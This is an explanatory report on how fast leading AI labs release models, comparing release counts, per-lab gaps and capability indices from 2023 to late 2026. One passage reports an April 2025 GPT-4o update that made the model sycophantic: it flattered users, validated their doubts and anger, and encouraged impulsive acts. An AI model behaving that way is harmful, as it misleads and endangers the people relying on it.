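# The shortening release cycle of AI models: evidence, causes and consequences

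## What counts as a release, and how long software and models used to take

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, rather than from hand-written rules as in older programs. A handful of companies known as labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. A lab's release cycle, the time between one of its leading models and the next, has become much shorter. OpenAI took almost three years to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but in the first half of 2026 it released a leading model about every five weeks, according to *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026).

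Those two intervals may not measure the same thing. For counting purposes, a release is the date on which a model becomes available to customers or the public, whether in an app, through a programming interface (which lets other companies' software send requests to the model) or as a download. A downloadable model is distributed as its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is called an open-weight model if anyone can download and run them. A lab's flagship is the most capable general model it offers at a given time. A point release is an update that keeps the generation number, such as a move from 5.4 to 5.5. Most problems with release counts arise because these definitions don't depend on how much work went into a model or how far it differs from the last one.

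### From training run to launch

Developers first collect and clean the data. Then comes pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. OpenAI explained when it launched GPT-4 that a base model may respond to a question in ways far from what the user wanted.

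Post-training turns the base model into a usable product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two main steps. First, engineers train the base model on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. Then they use reinforcement learning: the model produces answers to a prompt, the lab scores them (for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores are based on people's preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers save and test versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and a lab typically alternates between training and testing until it is satisfied with the results.

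Once a model is a candidate for launch, the checks become more formal. In 2025, OpenAI first tested candidates with question sets on mathematics, coding and conversation, then had its own staff use them for hours. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch. For its most advanced models, it added red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. Finally, it ran a trial with a small number of users. Each update after launch goes through some of these steps again.

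GPT-4 is the best-documented case of how long this process took in 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, training finished in August 2022. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month and eventually engaged more than 50. It tested the launch version internally on March 10, 2023, and released it to the public four days later, about seven months after training ended. OpenAI's launch post mentions six months of "iteratively aligning" the model, while the LifeArchitect.ai page *GPT 4* quotes the company on eight months of safety research and iteration. The same page dates the start of training to May 2022. If that is about right, training lasted some three months, and alignment and testing took more than twice as long.

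The outside experts worked on early versions and precursors of the launch model, so they did not have seven months with the product that customers received. The work also began before the training run. OpenAI spent the two years before the launch rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was the first test run of the new system. It finished training in early 2022, OpenAI (2022) reported, but the chatbot did not appear until the end of November.

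### What a new name can stand for

Some models released as new, such as GPT-4, are new base models, but many are older base models with more post-training. InstructGPT was GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions, and ChatGPT was trained from a model in the GPT-3.5 series in a similar way. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it in its first year, each with new post-training, without changing its name.

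A new model may also be a smaller copy of a larger one. Labs make such copies by distillation, in which they train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can be very cheap. Some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples generated by a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But distillation needs an existing teacher and cannot by itself advance the state of the art, so a distilled model ordinarily adds only to the number of releases.

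Version numbers are a poor guide to which of these a customer is getting. GPT-3.5 is numbered like a minor update but came from a fresh training run on a rebuilt system. GPT-4o's updates had no numbers. The name GPT-3 covers a family of models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced them, lists eight, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), and reserves the plain name for the largest.

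The view that only a new base model counts as a real advance was defensible in 2023 but is harder to defend now. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the GPT-4 base model with the post-trained version on multiple-choice exam questions and found that they did equally well on average. Post-training made the model easier to steer and less likely to give harmful answers, but its ability to pass exams came from pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A release that reuses an old base model may therefore be a large step or a trivial one, and the only way to tell is to test the model itself.

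European law nevertheless counts base models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The guidelines, which do not bind the courts, start a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run and include everything the same company does to it afterwards, before or after it goes on sale. A different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, a threshold that the Commission's *General FAQ* describes as high. On this reading, the five updates of GPT-4o produced no new model.

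Customers and journalists mostly count releases by name, and anyone who compiles a list must make further choices. Segreto lists text and reasoning models from seven labs, leaves out image and video models, and counts several models launched by one lab on one day as a single release. Other sensible rules would give a different total from the same events.

### How often older software changed

For a long time, companies sold software in boxes, and a new version was a notable event. Microsoft released Windows 95 in August 1995, Windows 98 in June 1998 and Windows XP in October 2001. Home users then waited until January 2007 for Windows Vista. Microsoft released new versions of Office at a similar pace, with Office 2003, 2007 and 2010.

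Once software could be delivered over the internet instead of in a box, most of the reason to wait between releases was gone. Google's Chrome browser was getting a new stable version about every three months when Anthony Laforge, a program manager, announced a six-week cycle in the Chromium Blog post *Release Early, Release Often* (2010). Under the old system, if a feature wasn't finished in time, its engineers rushed, everybody else waited for them, or the feature was held back for another three months. Laforge wanted smaller releases that left on schedule, like trains from Grand Central Station, so that a late feature could take the next one.

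Laforge also asked users not to read too much into the version numbers, which would climb faster because Chrome added a whole number with every release. Anyone who counted versions of Chrome in those years would have seen the pace double, even if the programmers were writing no more code than before.

Chrome has since shortened its release cycle further, to four weeks in 2021, and added weekly security updates in 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). It moved to a two-week cycle on September 8, 2026. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) gives as one reason that automated AI tools now help find so many flaws that need patching. Google offers a slower channel for organisations that cannot keep up.

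Companies could update websites even more often, because they changed the code on their own servers and users had nothing to install. By 2009 the photo-sharing site Flickr was releasing new code more than ten times a day. So frequent updates are older than the current AI industry, and a short interval between versions is not remarkable in itself.

A browser update can add features or break things, but programmers wrote each change and can list them. Post-training adjusts a model's weights, which affect every answer the model gives, and the lab has to test the model to find out what changed. Even at the base-model stage, where OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's average prediction error from runs that used a ten-thousandth of the computation, it wrote that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

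A list of model names would omit the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025, though it changed the product for users more than many numbered releases have. OpenAI expected the change to be so subtle that it didn't announce the update beforehand. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The results of the automated tests and the user trial had looked good. Some of the staff who tried the model thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The problem was plain by Sunday, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

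Businesses that build on a model face the same difficulty. When OpenAI opened GPT-4 to developers, the name "gpt-4" referred to whichever version the company recommended, and OpenAI moved customers to newer versions automatically. Developers who wanted to avoid these updates could request the March version by its date, but OpenAI promised to support it only until June 14, three months after launch.

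### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is the usual example of the older pace of AI releases, but secondary sources disagree about its length, partly because they disagree about when GPT-3 came out. The GPT-3 paper appeared on May 28, 2020. On June 11, OpenAI (2020) announced that outsiders could request access to its models, including GPT-3, in a private beta. It let people in gradually, which an article from that time, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, described as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives July 2020 as the release date.

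The release date is more certain. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, and *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported it the same day. Access was again partial at first. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got the model with a cap on use, developers joined a waiting list, and the public could not yet give it images.

The best starting point for GPT-3 is June 11, 2020, when customers could first request access. GPT-4 was released 1,006 days, or 33 months, later, on March 14, 2023. Counting from the GPT-3 paper adds two weeks, and counting from July subtracts about a month. Segreto gives 29 months, which doesn't fit any defensible pair of dates for the two models. That figure does match the time from the GPT-3 beta to the launch of ChatGPT, and may come from there.

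GPT-3.5 complicates the 33-month gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI had not announced it before ChatGPT appeared, as AIwire (2022) noted, and it was a series of models for different uses. If ChatGPT's debut counts as a flagship release, the gap splits into one interval of more than 29 months and another of about fifteen weeks. OpenAI also released InstructGPT during the 33 months and kept upgrading the models its customers used. The gap is also a single interval at a single company, which makes it weak evidence of how often the industry released models.

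Almost no other model then matched GPT-4 until early 2024. Willison (2024), a software developer who follows these models closely, wrote in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* on March 8 that it had been the undisputed champion for more than a year. This was a slight overstatement, since GPT-4 had been public for just under twelve months. He named four new rivals that performed near GPT-4's level or above it: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. All four had appeared between February 15 and March 7.

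## Counts of model releases since 2023

After several labs caught up with GPT-4 in early 2024, leading models began to come out often enough for outsiders to count them and look for a trend. Some people measure the pooled gap, which is the number of days between successive flagship releases by any lab in a group, while others measure the per-lab gap between one lab's own flagships. The press usually reports the pooled gap, which has fallen to a week or two. The per-lab gap is mostly one to three months and better shows how fast any one company is working.

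### Pooled counts

Segreto counted 67 flagship models released by seven labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) between the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 16, 2026. Eight came out in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in 2026. ARK Invest studied five US labs using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. ARK reported the median gap between releases, while Segreto reported the average.

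Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) gives a much broader count, based on a public tracker of 223 language models from ten labs. The report was generated automatically and carries a warning that its data may contain errors. The narrowest count covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. It comes from an animated chart that spread on the social network X in September 2026, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 repeated the figures in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026).

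| Count | Labs | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARK (median days) | Five in the US | 37.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 11 (early 2026) |
| Segreto (average days) | Seven | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to mid-July) |
| Keenable (average days) | Ten | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to July 31) |
| Chart in 新智元 (days) | OpenAI and Anthropic | 73 | – | – | 18 |

All four counts show a much shorter gap between releases in 2026 than in 2023, but they differ for the years in between. ARK and Segreto start from almost the same figure and are far apart a year later. Part of the reason may be that ARK uses the median, which a single long gap barely affects. For example, gaps of 2, 3, 5 and 50 days have a median of 4 and an average of 15. The rest of the difference must come from which labs and models each list includes. In 2025 ARK's gap grew while Segreto's halved, so whether releases sped up that year depends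 on the list.

The broad counts also suggest that growth has slowed. Keenable's total rose from 21 releases in 2023 to 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. The 55 releases in the first seven months of 2026 put the year on pace for about 94, an increase of only 12% over 2025. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), counted the major labs' models in Artificial Analysis's catalogue from November 2025 to August 2026 and found about 20 a month, with a flat trend. That is more than twice Keenable's rate for 2026, so the catalogue must include many models that Keenable's tracker leaves out.

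A flat total is compatible with Segreto's doubling. His 24 flagships in 2025 equal 29% of Keenable's total for that year, and his 23 in 2026 equal 42%. The two lists cover different labs, so the comparison is rough. But it is consistent with labs launching only slightly more models than before, with new versions of each lab's leading model making up a larger share.

Another way to measure the pace is to count only the models that take first place in a ranking. Keenable lists 27 of these on one benchmark index. The average of the last five gaps between them fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmark results into one score per model, found that no model since GPT-4 has stayed on top for much more than three months. Claude Opus 4.8 led one ranking for about a week before Claude Fable 5, also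 from Anthropic, passed it, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*.

### What adding labs does

If five labs each release a flagship model every 60 days, the pooled gap between releases is 12 days. If five more labs join at the same pace, the gap drops to 6 days, though no lab is releasing models any faster. When labs release at different rates, the pooled rate is the sum of their rates. Labs with gaps of 30, 60 and 120 days make 4, 2 and 1 releases in 120 days, or one about every 17 days between them.

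Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote in July 2026 that for most of the time since late 2022, only one or two labs at once had been at the top of its main index. By that July, six labs had a model that scored above 50, and four of them (SpaceXAI, Moonshot AI, Meta and Z.ai) had come within ten points of first place since early June. A count of "frontier" releases based on a score threshold would have added four labs in six weeks.

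The counts depend most on whether they include Chinese companies. 新智元 counted 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic between January 1 and September 22, 2026, or one every 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more in the same period. Including them shortens the average gap between releases to just over six days, the figure in the article's headline.

Counting releases across companies shows little about how often any one company releases models. In August 2026 a Korean newspaper reported that nine Chinese companies had released ten models since June, and IT之家's *70天超10款模型* (2026) listed ten with names and dates. One is a video generator. The other nine came out over 74 days, about nine days apart on average, but they came from seven companies, five of which appear only once. The list includes two DeepSeek models, a small and a large one of the same generation. The small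 one had the same structure and size as an earlier preview and differed only in its post-training.

Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, was the only company on the list to replace its flagship, moving from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in 63 days. Launch dates from Epoch AI's table and Willison's log of new models, *245 posts tagged “llm-release”*, give gaps of 83, 51, 55, 66, 63 and 101 days between GLM-4.6 in September 2025 and GLM-5.4 in November 2026, so Zhipu was no faster at the end of that period than at the beginning.

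Segreto attributes most of the shrinkage in the pooled gap to this composition effect, but his per-lab figures are also consistent with a real speed-up. He puts OpenAI's average gap at 103 days in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's at 116, 55 and 29. If the other five labs had kept to their 2024 rate, the acceleration of these two would have cut the pooled gap from 29 days to about 13, compared with the actual figure of 8. So on Segreto's list, new entrants and faster releases by other labs account for the smaller part of the change since 2024.

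### Counts for individual labs

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei avoided the problem by measuring how often each company updates its high-performance model. It surveyed five US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and four Chinese ones, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The average cycle since April 2026 was 44 days, a third of its earlier length, according to *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial news service 财闻. That implies an earlier cycle of about 130 days, but the summary gives no dates for the earlier period, which makes the comparison hard to check. Nine labs with a 44-day cycle would together release a model about every five days, so Nikkei's figure is compatible with the headline figure of six days.

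An average over nine companies can hide large differences among them. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts releases separately for five labs from the start of 2023 to June 2026. It was written to test a remark by business professor Ethan Mollick that releases were speeding up at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else, which he took as a possible sign of AI improving itself. It counts only distinct flagship models and major version changes: 13 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, 8 for Google, 7 for Meta and 5 for DeepSeek.

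Over the final four quarters, Anthropic made six such releases, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled over the whole period, and OpenAI's more than doubled. Google's rate was almost flat through 2025, then rose in the spring of 2026. DeepSeek's rate stayed steady. SwiftAlerts concluded that two of the five labs were accelerating.

Six releases a year is one every 61 days, and five is one every 73. Segreto reports intervals of 29 and 35 days for the same two labs in 2026. SwiftAlerts' window reaches back into 2025, but most of the twofold difference probably comes from what each author counted as a release. SwiftAlerts' rule is also hard to apply, because SwiftAlerts excludes point releases but lists GPT-5.5 and the series "Claude 1 through Opus 4.8" among its examples of what counts.

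The finding about Meta was already wrong in June. SwiftAlerts and Segreto both wrote that Meta had shipped no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, dated April 8, 2026, with a score almost equal to that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta then released version 1.1 on July 9, version 1.2 on August 5 and version 1.3 on September 2, after gaps of 92, 27 and 28 days. A larger model, Muse Wonder, followed in October. Willison wrote that "Meta AI are putting out a new model a month."

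Google has also sped up since the June count, so any divide between two accelerating labs and the rest was gone by the end of the summer. It released two models from Gemini Flash, its faster and cheaper line, in August and early September, and had released four versions of Gemini 4 by November 18.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships by date

The two leading companies' release dates are public, so anyone can check the time between each company's releases. The following table takes dates up to May 2026 from Epoch AI and later dates from the companies' own pages, Willison's log and other contemporary sources.

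| Anthropic's Opus line | Days since previous | OpenAI's GPT line | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | – | GPT-5, Aug 7, 2025 | – |
| Opus 4.1, Aug 5, 2025 | 75 | GPT-5.1, Nov 13, 2025 | 98 |
| Opus 4.5, Nov 24, 2025 | 111 | GPT-5.2, Dec 11, 2025 | 28 |
| Opus 4.6, Feb 5, 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.3 Codex, Feb 5, 2026 | 56 |
| Opus 4.7, Apr 16, 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.4, Mar 5, 2026 | 28 |
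| Opus 4.8, May 28, 2026 | 42 | GPT-5.5, Apr 23, 2026 | 49 |
| Opus 5, Jul 24, 2026 | 57 | GPT-5.6, Jul 9, 2026 | 77 |
| Opus 5.5, Sep 22, 2026 | 60 | GPT-6 Astra, Sep 3, 2026 | 56 |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra, Nov 17, 2026 | 75 |

Anyone who repeats this count could easily use the wrong date. Anthropic puts a date in the technical names of its models, but it isn't always the release date. Opus 4.5 has November 1 in its name, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) appeared on November 24. Using the dates in the names would change the first two gaps to 83 and 88 days. A model can also be announced months before its release. Epoch AI gives December 20, 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and April 16, 2025 as its release date. Some launches are gradual. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model went to selected customers on September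 3. Ordinary subscribers got it later.

The OpenAI column shows no acceleration. The first four gaps between releases average 53 days, and the last four average 64. GPT-5.3 Codex may not belong in the column, because OpenAI's Codex models are built for programming and the others are general-purpose. Leaving it out merges two gaps into one of 84 days and raises the average for the whole period from 58 days to 67. Constellation Research noticed the slowdown in September, writing that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

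OpenAI released four cheaper models between its two Astra models. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna came out on September 22. GPT-6.1 Sol followed on September 29, according to OpenAI, and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions. The 75 days between the Astra releases are therefore one gap if you count only flagships, but four gaps averaging 19 days if you count every general text model.

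Opus releases became more frequent. The first three gaps between them averaged 86 days, and the last four averaged 57. But the shortest gap ended in May 2026, and each gap since has been longer. As of November 23, 62 days after the release of Opus 5.5, Willison's log showed no successor.

Part of that speed-up also comes from counting only models named Opus as flagships. In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, from its cheaper middle range. Epoch AI scored it at 146.9, above the 144.3 of Opus 4.1, then the top Opus model. The margins of error overlap, so Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the better model. If it was, it became the flagship on September 29, which splits the 111-day gap between Opus 4.1 and the next Opus into 55 and 56 days.

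### If Claude Fable counts

The choice of model has mattered much more since June 9, 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at a higher price than Opus. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* called Opus the company's "once-flagship" line and said its future had been uncertain. Opus 5 followed in July and beat Fable 5 on most benchmarks at half the price, according to Constantin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (2026).

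The Opus and Fable lines have kept overtaking each other. In early September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the pair as the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. (Mythos is the same model with different safeguards, for approved users.) Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later that month. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's "prior flagship models", which were only a few weeks old. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) was more measured, saying Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work, though it also called the model "the new leading model". Fable 5.2 followed on November 9 (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*) and went to the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking.

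Anthropic dates Fable 5.1 only to September, but Willison's log places it before GPT-6 Astra, so it came out between September 1 and 3. That is precise enough to work out the gaps in three ways:

- **Opus only.** The gaps after Opus 4.8 are 57 and 60 days, and the current one had passed 60 by late November.
- **Fable only, as the most expensive line.** The gaps are about 85 and 68 days, slower than Opus.
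- **Both lines together.** The gaps after Opus 4.8 are 12, 45, about 40, about 20 and 48 days, an average of 33.

Counting both is most defensible if "flagship" means the most capable model on offer, since each of these models beat the previous one on at least one prominent measure. With Sonnet 4.5 included for the same reason, Anthropic's average gap between flagship releases was 66 days up to April 2026 and has been about 35 since. So Anthropic has been replacing its best model about twice as often, but it did this by running two top lines at once. Neither line alone has had releases more often than every six weeks.

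Counting cheaper models makes the pace look even faster. Constantin's headline describes Opus 5 as Anthropic's fourth model in two months, or about one every two weeks. In September, Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 six days after Opus 5.5, according to the *Release notes* for its apps.

### The forecast of a model a day

Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-model company Stability AI, reposted the chart of OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases as it spread on X. He wrote that at this rate there would be a new model every day by early 2027, crediting the idea to someone named Alex. 新智元 reported the remark and commented that the gap of six days between releases, counting both companies together, was already not far from that.

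The chart does not support a one-day gap between major releases by the end of March 2027. The gap fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026, which is about two halvings in three years. Getting from 18 days to one takes a little more than four halvings, which at the same pace would take about six years, until 2032. To meet the 2027 date, the gap would have to halve every six or seven weeks instead of every eighteen months. Because the chart covers two companies, a one-day gap would also require each of them to release a major model every other day.

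The date of 2032 deserves little confidence either, because it depends on only two points. Any curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. Two other curves fit equally well and give different dates. If the gap between releases shrinks by the same number of days each year, about 18, it reaches one day in 2027 and then zero, which is impossible. If the number of releases grows by the same amount each year, from 5 in 2023 to 20 in 2026, it reaches 365 in the 2090s.

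The starting point is also uncertain. A gap of 73 days in 2023 means five releases that year, and reasonable people could easily differ by one over what to include. Counting six releases would put daily releases seven years away, while counting four would put them five years away.

ARK's figures show that the trend behind such a forecast may not last. The median gap between releases fell from 37.5 days in 2023 to 13.5 in 2024, halving every eight months. Someone who extended that trend would have predicted a model a day from five US labs at about the start of 2027, as Mostaque did. But the gap widened to 17 days in 2025, and in early 2026 it was 11.

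Segreto bases his forecast on better data, with four yearly figures and a breakdown by lab. He expects the seven labs together to reach a release a day around 2029 or 2030. Extending each lab's own trend gives 2031 for Anthropic, 2033 for OpenAI, and either 2029 or never for Google, depending on which year's change one extends. But the intervals between OpenAI's dated flagship releases since GPT-5 show no downward trend.

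Segreto doubts his own projection for a different reason. Part of the recent speed-up came from labs releasing improvements in smaller pieces instead of saving them for one large annual launch. Labs can make that change only once, so a further halving would need some other cause, such as faster training or automated research.

Daily releases could still arrive early if the count is broad enough. On a list as broad as Tunguz's, with two new models every three days, the rate would have to rise by only half to reach one a day. But Tunguz found no rise between November 2025 and August 2026.

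## How much better each release is

A lab that releases models twice as often may be improving them twice as fast, or it may be dividing the same improvement into smaller steps. Telling which requires measuring each model's capability on a scale that stays consistent across releases. On the best available scale, improvement accelerated in late 2024. Since then, more frequent releases have mostly meant smaller improvements per release rather than faster progress.

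### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. So no single benchmark is much use for comparing GPT-4 with the models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks (41, by an Epoch AI count) into one scale.

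The joining relies on models that took more than one test. Suppose model A scores 95% on an old test and 30% on a new one, while model B has taken only the new test and scores 60%. The new test is evidently harder, and B is probably better than A, though nobody gave B the old test. Epoch AI makes all such comparisons at once. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and looks for the values that best reproduce the actual results through an S-shaped curve:

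expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. For models far above or below that level, differences in capability barely change the score, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how capable they are. Epoch AI therefore requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model an overall score.

Epoch AI set the ECI's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are only meaningful relative to one another. The scale is meant to be linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a more tangible unit called the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When the ECI was new, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the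 time horizon.

Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes some scores too high. They can also report only their flattering results. Epoch AI reduces this second problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. However, it refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when the model has not. Meta's Muse Spark had 154.6 points in the August 2026 edition and 152.6 in the September 1 edition. That difference is about as large as the gain from a new flagship model, so only scores from the same edition can be compared reliably.

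### What one release adds

In the September edition, Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises 2.3 points in 60 days (14 × 60/365). If five points still equal one doubling of the time horizon, a model released 60 days after the last one should handle tasks about 40% longer.

The following table compares that trend with what OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships delivered. All scores come from the September edition.

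| Model | ECI | 90% range | Days since previous | Gain | Gain at trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 98 | −0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 | 28 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 56 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 | 28 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | 49 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | 77 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
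| Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | 142.3–146.2 | 75 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 | 111 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 73 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 | 70 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | 42 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | 57 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.5 came out 49 days after GPT-5.4 and gained 2.2 points, slightly more than expected from the trend over that time. Opus 4.7 came out 70 days after its predecessor and gained 1.0 point, about a third of the expected gain. The August edition puts the two gains at 2.4 and 0.8 points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

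Both gains are small compared with the error ranges. Epoch AI calculates these ranges by recomputing the index on 500 randomly resampled versions of its data and taking roughly the middle 90% of each model's scores. GPT-5.4's range is almost four points wide, GPT-5.5's is five, and the two overlap. The overlap doesn't show that the models are equally good. They took many of the same tests, so an error in a test's estimated difficulty tends to push both scores the same way, and the difference between them is probably more certain than either score. But a one-point gain, like Opus 4.7's, is too small to tell from the index whether the model improved.

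Averaged over several releases, which is more informative than looking at one, neither Anthropic's Opus line nor OpenAI's line improved faster when its releases came closer together. The first three upgrades to Opus 4 came every 86 days on average and added 4.0 points each, or 17 points a year. The next three came every 56 days and added 2.2 points each, or 14 a year. OpenAI's figures changed less, from 2.1 points every 61 days to 1.6 points every 51 days. With only three releases in each group, the slight slowdown in both lines may be noise.

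Claude Fable 5.2 was a much larger step. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave it 174 points, five more than GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder. The two releases were 67 days apart, enough for 2.6 points at the usual rate. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* describes an earlier edition, in which Astra had 166 points and Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra's score rose by three points between those editions, and Fable 5.1's may have risen too, so Anthropic may have gained less than the ten points between 164 and 174 in those two months or so.

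Even with that correction, Fable 5.2 was well above the trend. Extending the September trend to November 12 gives 168.0, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record, and Fable 5.2's score of 174 is at the very top of that range. GPT-6.2 Astra joined it at the top of the index eight days later. The two models could be the start of a faster trend or a catch-up after a slow summer. The September edition lists 20 models released between June 12 and August 13, and none of them beat Fable 5, which came out on June 9. By mid-August the record was two points below the trend line.

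### Whether progress has accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test for acceleration. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Taking the logarithm turns steady doubling into a straight line, so only faster doubling counts as acceleration.

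Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line from 2023 onward. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all others. A third was a line whose slope could change once, at whatever date best fit the data. The other five curved upward, each more sharply than the last: a line with a slowly growing slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

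A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early data only, for example up to June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far its predictions were from the later results. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve and repeated the test. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping single observations or blocks of data changed which curve predicted best.

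Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the precise growth rate is uncertain and acceleration may be continuing. The September edition of the ECI also fits the two-line pattern, with non-reasoning models improving by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. Its reasoning line starts almost five points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

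WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that labs have not concentrated on in training. Epoch AI also had only one year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. Even so, progress may not have sped up as much outside programming and mathematics. The other three measures rely heavily on those two fields, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. The study also does not isolate a cause. Longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines another possible cause, AI's help with research.

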